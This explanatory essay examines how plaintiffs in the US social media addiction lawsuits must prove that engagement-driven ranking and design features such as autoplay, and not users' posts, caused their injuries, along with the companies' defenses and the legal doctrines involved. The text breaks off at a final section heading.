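# Proving in court that an optimization objective, not content, caused harm

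## What the lawsuits allege and must prove

Thousands of lawsuits in the United States accuse social media companies of injuring children through the design of their products. The defendants are Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google (YouTube), ByteDance (TikTok) and Snap (Snapchat). The plaintiffs are states, school districts and individuals, and they allege that the companies deliberately designed the platforms to keep young users hooked, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What’s the latest in the trials* (2026). Among the individual plaintiffs, two teenagers whose case went to trial in Los Angeles in October 2026 blamed the apps for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported. The companies deny the claims and dispute the term "social media addiction", the plaintiffs' name for the underlying condition.

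In an individual case, the jury must decide whether the posts made the plaintiff ill, whether the platform's design did, or whether she would have fallen ill anyway. This is hard to decide because she was exposed to the posts and the design together for years. She saw an enormous number of posts, nearly all from other users, on a product that chose them for her, started the next video automatically and sent her notifications after she had put the phone down. US law largely protects companies from liability for what users post, so she has to show that the design made her ill, and she will probably lose if her evidence points only to the posts.

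### What the machinery consists of

An engagement objective is the measure of user activity that a company builds or trains a system to increase. The simplest example is time spent on the app, and others include predicted clicks, comments and return visits. Engineers and managers choose this measure of success, and users never see it.

A ranking model is the trained system that decides the order in which a particular user sees the available posts. Engineers train it on records of what people did with earlier posts so that it can estimate how likely this user is to take actions such as tapping a new post, watching it to the end or sending it to a friend. The company turns those estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. A post's subject affects its score only to the extent that it helps predict what the user will do, unless the engineers add a separate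 rule about subject matter.

A design feature is part of the product itself, as distinct from the posts users see through it. Autoplay, endless scroll and notifications come up most in the lawsuits. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering leader at Facebook, told Scientific American (*What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*) that the company built endless scroll and autoplay to increase time spent, and chose notifications based on how often they bring people back.

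In practice, design features, optimization objectives and content occur together. Béjar recalls that Instagram once showed a "you're all caught up" message when a user reached the end of the new posts. Later the company put suggested posts at the bottom of the feed so that people could keep scrolling. The endless feed is a design feature, and it needs a ranking system to pick the suggestions. The plaintiffs would say that system's objective is engagement, but the suggestions the user sees are still other people's posts.

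### Why the plaintiffs sue over design

The bundling matters more because a platform is not liable for its users' posts the way a newspaper is for the letters it prints. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars anyone from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two court decisions about early online services. In 1991 a federal court in New York likened CompuServe to a bookshop because it did not review what appeared in its forums. A bookshop is not liable for a libel in something it sells unless it knew or had reason to know of it. In 1995 a New York state court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it did moderate its message boards. A service that moderated therefore took on more legal risk than one that did nothing. Section 230 removed that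 disadvantage, and a companion provision protects services that take down objectionable material in good faith. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Scientific American that the law's core function is preventing "crushing content-moderation burdens" on internet intermediaries.

Section 230 covers only information from "another" provider, so a company is still responsible for what it writes itself. It does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property law. The social media plaintiffs rely on a third limit, which is that the protection applies only when a claim treats the service as a publisher or speaker. Suppose a girl with an eating disorder alleges that Instagram showed her posts praising starvation and that Meta should have removed them. That claim would hold Meta responsible as the publisher of other people's posts, which Section 230 protects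 against. If she instead alleges that Meta built a feed with no stopping point, knew that children could not stop using it and told nobody, she can argue that her claim would be the same whatever the posts contained.

The First Amendment is a second obstacle. It bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has long treated a damages award in a private lawsuit as government action for this purpose. The users who wrote the posts were speaking, and the platform may have been too, because choosing and arranging other people's speech can itself be protected expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied that idea to platforms that curate feeds under their own content standards, but it expressly did not decide whether the idea covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely for engagement might belong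 to that undecided category, though real feeds usually mix engagement predictions with content rules.

Plaintiffs therefore have strong legal reasons to focus on design, whether or not design is what hurt them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a longtime defender of Section 230, thinks the distinction between design and content is "illusory". He told Scientific American that platforms are publishers, and that publishing means gathering, organizing and distributing posts. In his view, if plaintiffs can escape Section 230 by describing the same injury as a design problem, they will always do so, and little will remain of the statute. Dickinson thinks the distinction is real, though unsettled. He says the contents of a book differ from the way a printer makes it, and compares a modern platform to a slot machine that is tailored to the player's favorite games and spins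 again by itself.

Goldman is surely right about how lawyers will plead, but that does not settle whether a particular injury depended on the content, which is a factual question governed by the law of causation. Judges have disagreed about where the statutory line falls.

### The elements of the two main claims

A plaintiff claiming negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law awards damages for that kind of harm. In a suit against a platform, the alleged breach is a design decision that a reasonably careful company would not have made, such as turning autoplay on by default for a ten-year-old.

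Failure to warn is a separate claim. For the negligent form, California's pattern instruction, CACI 1222, requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant made or supplied the product; that it knew or should have known that the product was dangerous in foreseeable use and that users would not realize this; that it gave no adequate warning, although a reasonable company would have; and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in her harm. To prove causation, she must show that she or her parents would have acted on a warning, whereas a design claim requires her to show what a safer product would have done for her. This can be hard to prove because a nine-year-old is unlikely to read a warning, and a parent who was already worried about the phone may not have needed one.

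### The tests for causation

Under the but-for test, the oldest test of factual cause, the defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. California courts long gave juries this test in an instruction on "proximate cause". In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a 12-year-old had drowned in a lake, and a jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a proximate cause of his death. The California Supreme Court considered whether to replace the instruction with one on "substantial factor". It disapproved the old wording, which it thought misled jurors into looking for the nearest cause in time or place.

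The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a current standard instruction for civil juries, treats conduct as a substantial factor if a reasonable person would say that it helped cause the harm. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The Council quotes the California Supreme Court's explanation that even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is a substantial factor.

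The substantial-factor instruction favors plaintiffs less than it seems to, because it still includes the but-for test. An optional last sentence tells jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, and the Council warns that omitting the sentence may be an error in some cases. The Council cites *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles and the company replied that the collision would have broken them anyway. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on the company's theory. The platforms similarly argue that a violent home or an earlier trauma would have caused a plaintiff's harm anyway.

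To decide causation, jurors compare the plaintiff's life with what it would have been without the defendant's conduct, which the Judicial Council of California defines as the culpable act or omission on which she bases her claim. In a design case, then, they should imagine a life in which Instagram still existed and other users posted the same things, but the company had left out the features or the ranking objective that made it negligent. Nobody has observed that life, and a different ranking objective would have shown her different posts, so the comparison changes the content along with the design.

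Depression usually has several causes. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant remains liable even if someone or something else also contributed substantially to the harm. Bullying at school and a compulsive feed can therefore both be legal causes of the same illness. The instruction applies only to negligence, and judges must adapt it for product liability.

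The but-for requirement also has an exception for independent causes that would each have been enough alone to cause the harm. The textbook case is two fires, either of which would have burned down the house. California courts have applied the exception to a smoker who had also been exposed to asbestos. A teenager who used three apps for hours a day could try the same argument against a company that blames the other two, but she would have to show that each app was enough alone to cause her harm.

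The plaintiff must prove all this to the civil standard, "more likely than not". Plaintiff Magazine's *what an expert needs to know to testify on causation* describes this to trial lawyers as 51 percent confidence, although strictly anything over half is enough. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant, according to a decision that the Judicial Council of California quotes. The plaintiff need not rule out every other explanation, but she needs expert testimony if the causal question lies beyond common experience, as the effect of a feed on an adolescent's mental health likely does.

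Experts and judges divide causation into two questions. General causation is whether a product can cause this kind of injury at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's injury. Suppose that 10 in every 100 light users of an app become depressed, that 15 in every 100 heavy users do, and that heavy use accounts for the whole difference. General causation is then established, but 10 of the 15 depressed heavy users would have become depressed anyway, so the chance that the app caused the depression of any one of them, chosen at random, is one in three. If RR is the heavy users' rate divided by the light users' rate, this chance is (RR − 1)/RR, which exceeds one half only when RR is greater than 2.

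If the effect is smaller, the plaintiff needs evidence about herself, such as when her symptoms began, what else was happening, and whether she improved when she stopped. The formula is also too strict in that it ignores people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner or more severely. California courts count prolonging or aggravating an illness as harm in toxic-exposure cases. But the example makes the plaintiff's case look easier to prove than it is, because it measures the effect of heavy use, and she still has to connect her heavy use to the design.

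Plaintiffs who prove factual cause may still lose, because courts also limit liability for public policy reasons. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a family sued Apple after a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into their car. They argued that Apple should have built in a feature to lock the app while a user was driving. A California appeals court upheld the pretrial dismissal of the case, holding that Apple owed the family no duty and that its design was not a proximate cause of the crash.

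### The two proceedings and their test cases

Most of the lawsuits belong to one of two large groups. The federal proceeding, MDL 3047, is before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. It is a multidistrict litigation (MDL), which gathers similar cases from federal courts around the country before one judge. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes four tracks within it: minors and their parents, who allege personal injury; school districts, which allege that the platforms created a mental health crisis in their schools; state attorneys general; and Native American tribes. The California state proceeding, JCCP 5255, is before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. Neither is a class action, so each injured person keeps her own case and would have to prove specific causation for herself.

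The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 3,137 cases pending in the federal proceeding on August 3, 2026. *Social Media Addiction Lawsuit October 2026* (Levine, 2026), a guide on an attorney-advertising site, puts the panel's count at 3,824 by October 1. In March, Scientific American reported roughly 1,600 cases in the California proceeding. National totals are less certain. *Social Media Companies Continue To Settle Lawsuits For Millions* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 in November, well above the sum of the federal and California cases.

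No court could try so many cases one by one, so judges pick a few test cases, called bellwethers, to go first. Gonzalez Rogers chose 11, five of them personal injury cases and six from school districts. A bellwether verdict does not bind the other plaintiffs. Goldman explained to Bansal that bellwethers are meant to give both sides enough information to work out a resolution, which in practice means agreeing on a settlement amount.

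Only one individual's case had produced a jury verdict by October. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman known as K.G.M. The companies have appealed. The other main cases ended in settlements. The first federal school case settled in May for $27 million, and in August Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). The second Los Angeles trial stopped in November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled.

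## Why plaintiffs blame the pursuit of engagement

The plaintiffs trace their injuries to how social media companies make money. The companies sell advertising, so a user who stays longer sees more ads and brings in more revenue. The California plaintiffs' *Master Complaint (Personal Injury)*, a shared pleading filed in May 2023, alleges that the companies designed their feeds and features to maximize young people's use. It alleges that this use became compulsive, meaning that users could not readily stop despite the harm, and led to depression, anxiety, eating disorders, self-harm and suicide. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the school districts' theory in similar terms in the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026).

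Written out in full, the theory is a chain of four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Managers turn the business goal into a metric, such as time spent. Internal targets and the testimony of the people who set them would show this.
2. Engineers build the ranking system to raise the metric, and managers keep a new feature if it raises the metric in tests. The evidence is in the ranking code, the test results and the records of launch decisions.
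3. The feed and the features produce compulsive use in some young people. Experiments that switch a feature off for randomly chosen users can show its effect on use, but a clinical measure of lost control has to show that the use was compulsive.
4. Compulsive use makes a particular plaintiff ill. Population studies bear on whether this can happen at all, and her medical records and phone data on whether it happened to her.

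### How a feed is ranked

Meta's engineers described the ranking step for Explore, the part of Instagram where people discover new posts, in Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023). The software first picks a few thousand candidates out of billions of posts. A fast, rough model cuts these to about 100. A larger neural network then predicts what the user will do with each post, and the system combines the predictions into a score:

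score = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less) + …

P is the estimated probability of an action, and W is the weight that the company gives it. "See less" is a request for fewer posts of that kind, so it counts against the post. The general formula is the sum of W times P over all the actions. A final pass can remove harmful posts or break up a run of posts from one account.

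Suppose the system is ranking two posts for a 14-year-old girl. One is a classmate's beach photo, and the other is a video in which a stranger asks whether a singer has become too thin. A like has a weight of 1, and the engineers raise the weight of a comment from 2 to 5. The numbers are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score when a comment weighs 2 | Score when a comment weighs 5 |
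|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classmate's photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Video about the singer | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The photo leads under the old weights and the video under the new ones, although neither post has changed and the girl's predicted behavior is the same. The order flips once a comment counts for more than about 3.3 likes. The engineers could cause or reverse this change without having any view about thinness. If the chance that she asks to see less is 1 percent for the photo and 5 percent for the video, a "see less" weight of 3 puts the photo back in front, with a score of 0.37 to the video's 0.35.

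Plaintiffs want to blame changes to the ranking weights because the company itself makes them. But these changes affect a user only by changing which posts she sees first. Content is therefore the mediator between the ranking objective and any injury, which makes ranking harder to separate from content than a feature like autoplay.

The formula also shows that the company pursues engagement by choosing which actions to predict and how much weight to give each one. Training makes the neural network's predictions more accurate, but accurate predictions alone would not keep anyone online. Meta's engineers describe an automated search for good settings, in which they specify a goal metric and limit how far other metrics may fall. A plaintiff who wants to prove what the system was for therefore needs the goal metric and the weights on the predicted actions, as well as the model.

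Companies seldom publish their weights, but X (formerly Twitter), which is not one of the defendants, has done so. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post on X's code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. For original posts, X adds 15 to the reply weight when the author and the reader follow each other. If such a post has a 10 percent chance of a reply, the bonus raises that part of its score from 0.5 to 2. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan studied an earlier release and found that Twitter stored the weights apart from the code because it needed to adjust them often. He also warned that doubling a post's score does not double its reach. Someone who used an app for eight years may well have seen feeds ranked under many formulas, so one set of weights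 proves little about her whole history.

Meta discloses some of what it predicts. Its *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists how long a user is likely to spend on a post and how likely the first post is to keep her in the feed for the rest of the session. The second prediction is very close to what the plaintiffs allege, but without the weights nobody can tell how much it affects the order of posts.

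Meta describes the purpose differently. Lada, Wang and Yan, managers at the company, wrote in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) that the feed's many predictions serve one primary objective, "long-term value" for the user. Meta measures this by asking people in surveys whether a post was worth their time. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes more than 100 prediction models for Facebook's feed, including one that predicts the answer to that survey question. But Meta lists that model below the group it uses most often, which includes models that predict whether a user will click on a post, view it or watch its video.

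*Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), written by privacy advocates and legal scholars in support of the states suing Meta, argues that Meta's recommendation system maximizes usage because the company sells users' attention to advertisers. It contrasts this system with earlier ones, which typically aimed at relevance or at what users said they wanted.

The plaintiffs' best argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that time spent includes both the hours a girl wants to spend on Instagram and the hours she cannot stop herself from spending there, with no distinction between them. If a company tunes its feed to increase time spent, the feed will tend to favor whatever produces either kind of hour. The process can also reinforce itself. Meta's engineers can update the Explore models every hour and can search for posts similar to those a user has liked, saved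 or shared, so an evening of saving diet videos may bring a girl more of them without anyone at Meta having decided that she should see them. Surveys could correct for this, but only if the company gives them enough weight.

### How features are said to work whatever the posts

The case against the design features is more direct, because the plaintiffs say that they work regardless of which posts pass through them.

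Many older sites made readers click for the next page when they reached the bottom. An endless feed loads more posts before they get there. EPIC calls the lost click a point of "friction", a natural moment to decide whether to stop, and compares its removal to casinos keeping out clocks and daylight. Autoplay removes the same moment by starting the next video before the viewer has chosen it. EPIC points out that Meta could bring back the "next page" and "play" buttons without reviewing or removing any posts.

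Notifications reach people who have already stopped using an app. According to EPIC, a Meta patent describes software that sends an alert when the user is most likely to respond, based on her location and past clicks, and holds alerts back if she begins to ignore them. The company decides when a notification arrives, even if it announces something another person did. TikTok, for instance, sends minors no notifications from 9 or 10 p.m., depending on their age, until 8 a.m.

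Visible like counts affect both the person who posts and the people who see the post. The plaintiffs argue that adolescents already worry about status and approval, and that the counts give them a number to check and compare with their friends'. Snapchat's Streaks may be the purest example of a feature that works regardless of content. A Streak counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures, and it ends if they miss a day. The plaintiffs cite Snap's 2018 research, in which more than a third of users said that keeping a Streak going was extremely or very important.

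The plaintiffs attribute much of this to intermittent reward. On a variable-ratio schedule, a reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts, as on a slot machine, and behavior learned this way is unusually persistent. *When Screens Take Over* (2026), a guide from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, applies the idea to phones. A teenager does not know whether she will find new likes, so she keeps checking, and the anticipation releases dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward and addiction.

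The Master Complaint alleges that the apps deliberately withhold and release rewards on a schedule an algorithm sets for each user. This is a much stronger claim than saying that rewards arrive unpredictably, which would be true of likes on any platform because people send them when they feel like it. To prove that a company timed the likes, the plaintiffs would need its code or its engineers' testimony. Evidence that likes release dopamine would not help much to prove either claim, since ordinary pleasures release it too.

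None of these features would hold anyone's attention on an empty feed. An endless feed keeps people scrolling because some of the posts are good, much as a slot machine keeps people playing because it sometimes pays out. The claim that a feature works "whatever is shown" can therefore only mean that its effect does not depend on any particular post or subject. That may be enough for the plaintiffs' legal purposes, but the harm still could not occur without content.

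### From heavy use to illness

People can use a product heavily without using it compulsively. The plaintiffs allege that time spent on Snapchat rose by over 200 percent after Snap introduced Spotlight, an endless feed of short videos. Even if Spotlight caused the whole increase, users may have spent more time on Snapchat simply because they liked it. Evidence of compulsion has to show that people try and fail to stop, or at least expect to fail. The plaintiffs come closer to this with survey figures in the *Master Complaint (Personal Injury)*. According to the complaint, over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds report using one of the apps "almost constantly" and admit that this is too much, and more than half of those teenagers say they would struggle to cut back. But a jury could not determine from a survey like this which feature is responsible, or whether any is.

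The plaintiffs say compulsive use causes illness in several ways, some of which depend on content more than others. Lost sleep suits their case best, because a user who stays up scrolling loses sleep whatever is on the screen. Much the same is true when scrolling displaces sport and play. Social comparison suits their case less well, because a girl who comes away from Instagram hating her body has usually been looking at pictures of other people, even if the like counts sharpened the comparison and the endless feed prolonged it. Photo filters that slim a face fall somewhere in between, since users make the pictures with a tool the company built.

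Judge Kuhl noticed this problem early and discussed it in *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2023), her ruling on the companies' request to dismiss the claims. The plaintiffs had alleged that girls who spend more time on the apps are more likely to develop disordered eating, which can be read as blaming the design, but also that "thinspiration" posts lower self-esteem, which blames the content. One plaintiff, M.C., claimed compulsive use, anorexia, depression and poor sleep. A jury in such a case would have to decide how much the lost sleep and the pictures each contributed, and whether the compulsive use came before or after the illness.

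The national statistics in the Master Complaint are weaker evidence. The plaintiffs cite a 57 percent rise in youth suicide rates and a 117 percent rise in emergency room visits for anxiety disorders. National rates can rise for many reasons, so they cannot isolate the effect of one app, let alone of autoplay. The plaintiffs rely on expert witnesses to isolate those effects.

### The features and the objective behind them

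Most complaints present the company's features as the wrongdoing and its objective as the motive. Montgomery County, Maryland (2023), for example, accused YouTube of designing features to keep users on its site for as long as possible. In the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the school districts' lawyers begin the case against each company with its business model, but they give Meta's only about two pages, compared with 35 on its alleged failure to take reasonable care. The safer designs that the California plaintiffs propose would also leave the objective unchanged. The examples Judge Kuhl quotes include age verification, parental controls and default limits on the length and frequency of sessions, all of which a company could adopt while still ranking content for engagement.

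Some plaintiffs also attack the objective itself. In California, they allege that Google designs YouTube's algorithms to maximize "watch time". But lawyers have a good reason to prefer claims about features, because Section 230 protects the companies from liability for content. In the Social Media Victims Law Center video *How Do Social Media Algorithms Intensify Addiction or Mental Health Issues?*, a speaker for the plaintiffs' law firm separates algorithms from compulsive use because people associate algorithms with content.

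Suppose a jury finds that autoplay kept a girl from sleeping and that the lack of sleep made her depressed. The jury has blamed autoplay, but not necessarily the pursuit of engagement that may have led to it. A company could have added autoplay simply because many people find it convenient. To blame the objective, the plaintiffs would have to show that the girl would have been better off if the company had been trying to increase something other than engagement.

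Company records could supply much of that proof. If managers kept autoplay because it raised time spent, and would otherwise have dropped it, then the objective is a but-for cause of the feature and, through the feature, of the harm. Evidence that managers rejected a safer design would be even stronger. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026* retells a former Facebook engineer's story that the company could have slowed its algorithm at night to help children sleep, but chose not to. The story is secondhand, and it would implicate the objective only if the company refused because it expected to lose engagement.

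An injured plaintiff can win a negligence claim without proving that the company was pursuing engagement. Evidence of that objective still helps her, because it explains why the company made its decision and makes the decision look less like an oversight.

EPIC wants the courts to go further. It reads the states as claiming that Meta has a duty not to build ranking systems that maximize usage without limit. EPIC argues that Meta could meet that duty without filtering out any post, by ranking for relevance or for users' stated preferences. This claim would challenge the objective itself, but it is the hardest version to prove, because a different ranking would have shown the girl different posts. The plaintiffs would need to know what happens to similar users when the features stay the same and only the ranking objective changes.

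## Why the companies blame content and circumstances

The companies dispute the plaintiffs' account of what caused the harm. They say that a feature harms nobody until it shows somebody's post, that choosing the order of posts is protected speech, that adolescents become ill for many other reasons, and that social media addiction is not an established illness. Defendants may argue in the alternative, so these arguments do not all have to be consistent with one another.

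### The claim that content does the harm

Meta (2025) made the legal case for blaming content in a brief to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Every claim, the company argued, rests on "an alleged addiction to consuming content", and the features are only its means of organizing and presenting what users post. The brief likens the features to a publisher's ordinary work:

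| Feature | What Meta says it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Ranking and notifications | Deciding when, how and to whom to deliver users' posts |
| Endless scroll | Deciding how long a newspaper is, or how many pages an article fills |
| Disappearing posts | Deciding when to publish something and when to withdraw it |
| Limits on hours of use | Deciding when people may come in and read |
| Like counts | Publishing users' opinions, as Yelp does with star ratings |

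The comparison works well for ranking, which decides what people read, but badly for time limits. A default that ends a child's session after an hour would not remove or reorder any posts, and the precedent Meta cites concerns who may open a Twitter account.

Meta also had to distinguish its case from *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged fast driving. Meta argues that the filter was dangerous whether or not anyone posted or viewed a picture made with it. The difference is real, because nobody can scroll through a feed without posts.

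Meta argues that a failure-to-warn claim also seeks to hold it liable for what users post. It cites *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), a case about an app that let teenagers receive anonymous replies to their questions. Bullied users and the parent of a child who died by suicide sued, and the Ninth Circuit rejected both their design claim and their warning claim as attempts to hold the company liable for what users wrote. But a warning that an app is hard to stop using would describe the app, and Meta could give it without changing or removing any post. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the warning claims against Meta proceed for much the same reason.

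Section 230 depends on which duty the company allegedly broke, so Meta could make all these arguments while accepting the plaintiffs' allegations as true for the appeal. At K.G.M.'s trial, the question was factual. Meta later asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict, arguing that the evidence had repeatedly tied K.G.M.'s troubles to what she viewed, not to autoplay or endless scroll, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) records that K.G.M. had also testified that she used Instagram and not Facebook because she liked Instagram's content. Facebook also has an endless feed, likes and notifications, so the defense can fairly ask why those features did not keep her on Facebook. One possible answer is that she came to Instagram for the content and then found it hard to leave because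 of the features.

Eric Goldman makes the same argument in Tech Brew's *What will social media look like in the future?* (2026), saying that the plaintiffs are addicted to third-party content. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), asks readers to imagine Instagram with every feature intact but nothing to watch except paint drying. He argues that nobody would get hooked or sue. In Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, Casey Newton instead imagines keeping the posts about eating disorders and self-harm, but making users tap to see each one and turning off autoplay and notifications. It seems obvious to him that fewer people would be harmed.

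Some invented numbers show how the two experiments fit together. Suppose that, out of every 100 users, this many come to harm:

| | User taps for each post | Feed never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Only paint drying | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary Instagram posts | 10 | 15 |

Masnick compares the rows and finds that the harm disappears without the content, while Newton compares the columns and finds that some of it disappears without the endless feed. Both can be right. If the feed never prevents harm, five of the 15 victims were harmed by the content and the feed together, and both are but-for causes of their injuries. The other ten would have been harmed even without the feed.

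The companies' argument is factually wrong if an experiment holds the posts constant, removes a feature and finds less harm. Newton predicts that result but cites no measurement of it. The argument also fails legally if appeals courts agree with Judge Kuhl that a claim can survive Section 230 even though the harm required content. Judges have so far split. Gonzalez Rogers accepted Meta's view of several features in 2023, while the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a Section 230 defense in April 2026, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

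### Ranking as the company's own speech

In their Section 230 defense, the companies treat posts as other people's speech. They also argue that arranging those posts is their own speech under the First Amendment. Meta's brief quotes *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court wrote that platforms "are making expressive choices" when they decide what a feed displays and in what order. Meta told Judge Kuhl that K.G.M.'s claims would force it to change how it curates content. After the verdict, YouTube's lawyers argued that K.G.M. "directly targeted speech" by attacking likes, notifications and curated feeds, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026).

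This argument is strong for ranking. If a jury makes Instagram pay for putting diet videos at the top of a girl's feed, it penalizes a choice about what she sees, and Instagram will probably show fewer diet videos to everyone. The argument is much weaker for autoplay, and Judge Kuhl rejected it for endless scroll because she thought the feature's alleged effect did not depend on what the posts contained.

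*Moody* left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behavior is expression, so Meta's ranking records are important. Meta's brief refers to "countless editorial choices", but if the records show that managers raised the weight on comments only because comments increased time spent, it is hard to see what opinion anyone was expressing. Records of real judgments about content would support Meta's argument, but they would also make the company look more responsible for what the girl saw. The brief also relies on precedents that protect "neutral tools". The two positions are compatible, since a newspaper can print readers' letters without endorsing them and still express itself by choosing which to print, but a plaintiff's lawyer will surely ask how a tool can be neutral and express a view.

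A court could also accept that ranking is speech and decide that protecting children justifies a limit on it. The Ninth Circuit largely upheld a California law aimed at addictive feeds, and Google, Meta and TikTok filed new suits against it two months later, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, TikTok launch new challenge to Calif. social media law*.

### Other causes of illness

A Meta spokesperson called teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and denied that anyone could trace it to one app, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The statement combines the defense that other things make teenagers ill, such as the trauma in K.G.M.'s childhood, with the defense that a teenager who used four apps cannot say which one hurt her. ByteDance used the second defense before K.G.M.'s trial, arguing that her expert's evidence was not enough to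 blame TikTok. Calvert (2026), in *Public Schools and Social Media Addiction*, expected the same difficulty in the school cases, where jurors would have to divide any fault among the platforms.

The defense also draws on population research, in three ways:

- **The associations are small.** If hours online and depression scores have a correlation of 0.1, the hours account for 0.1², or 1 percent, of the variation in the scores.
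- **The results are mixed.** Studies of different ages, apps and symptoms disagree, which is awkward for an expert who says that the product causes illness in general.
- **The cause may run the other way.** A depressed girl may go online because she is depressed, and she may even find some comfort there.

Masnick overstates the evidence when he writes that researchers have looked for a causal link between social media and harm and failed "every time". Some experiments in which adults gave up Facebook for a few weeks found small improvements in well-being. He also says that cigarettes, unlike social media, cause cancer regardless of what else is happening in a smoker's life. But most smokers never get lung cancer, and asbestos exposure makes smokers considerably more likely to get it.

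A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an app adds 10 points to the depression scores of five teenagers in every 100 and leaves the others unaffected. The average rises by only half a point, which a study could easily miss. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board objected that most children who use social media have no severe problems, as Calvert (2026) reports in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, but the same would be true of the teenagers who use this imaginary app.

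Since an illness can have more than one legal cause, a company cannot win just by pointing to abuse at home. It needs the jury to believe that the plaintiff would have been just as ill without the app. Medical records could refute that if they show that she became ill after her use became compulsive, improved when she lost her phone, and relapsed when she got it back. For teenagers in general, the most direct refutation would be an experiment in which reducing use or removing a feature for a randomly chosen group improved their mental health.

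### Whether heavy use is an addiction

The companies dispute the word "addiction", with some support from psychiatric manuals. The American Psychiatric Association's manual recognizes gambling disorder but has no diagnosis for social media addiction. Without agreed criteria, an expert has no standard way to distinguish a girl who cannot stop using an app from one who loves using it. Hours of use are not enough to tell them apart, because many teenagers spend hours a day on these apps and are well.

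Masnick says studies give very little support to the idea of social media addiction. He also worries that if anything that makes people use a service more counts as addictive, somebody could sue a forum for adding GIFs. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar whom Calvert quotes, points out that television series and novels use cliffhangers to keep people watching and reading. A cliffhanger is the same for every reader, though, and Newton would presumably reply that platforms study each user's behavior to find out what will keep that user on the app.

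No element of negligence requires a diagnosis, so the missing one hurts the plaintiffs less than it might seem to. K.G.M. sought damages for depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, all of which doctors diagnose, and she used addiction to explain how the features led to them. Official recognition can also come late. American psychiatrists did not classify gambling with drug addictions until 2013.

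To overcome this defense, researchers would need a measure of loss of control that separates distressed users from enthusiastic ones and predicts later illness better than hours of use do. If no such measure exists, "addiction" may describe little more than heavy use, in harsher terms.

### YouTube as a streaming service

YouTube argued throughout K.G.M.'s trial that it is a video service and not social media, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). If so, the plaintiffs' evidence about approval from friends applies poorly to YouTube, and studies of social media as a whole may be weak evidence about it.

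Google's pretrial motion makes this harder to believe. The company asked Judge Kuhl to rule out liability for letting K.G.M. receive comments and likes on her YouTube videos, and people don't generally use Netflix that way. The label also doesn't affect autoplay, which K.G.M. said had contributed to her addiction. YouTube would need evidence that she used it much as people use television and that autoplay made little difference to how long she watched. The jury assigned YouTube 30 percent of the liability, according to American University (2026).

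### Critics who do not side with Meta

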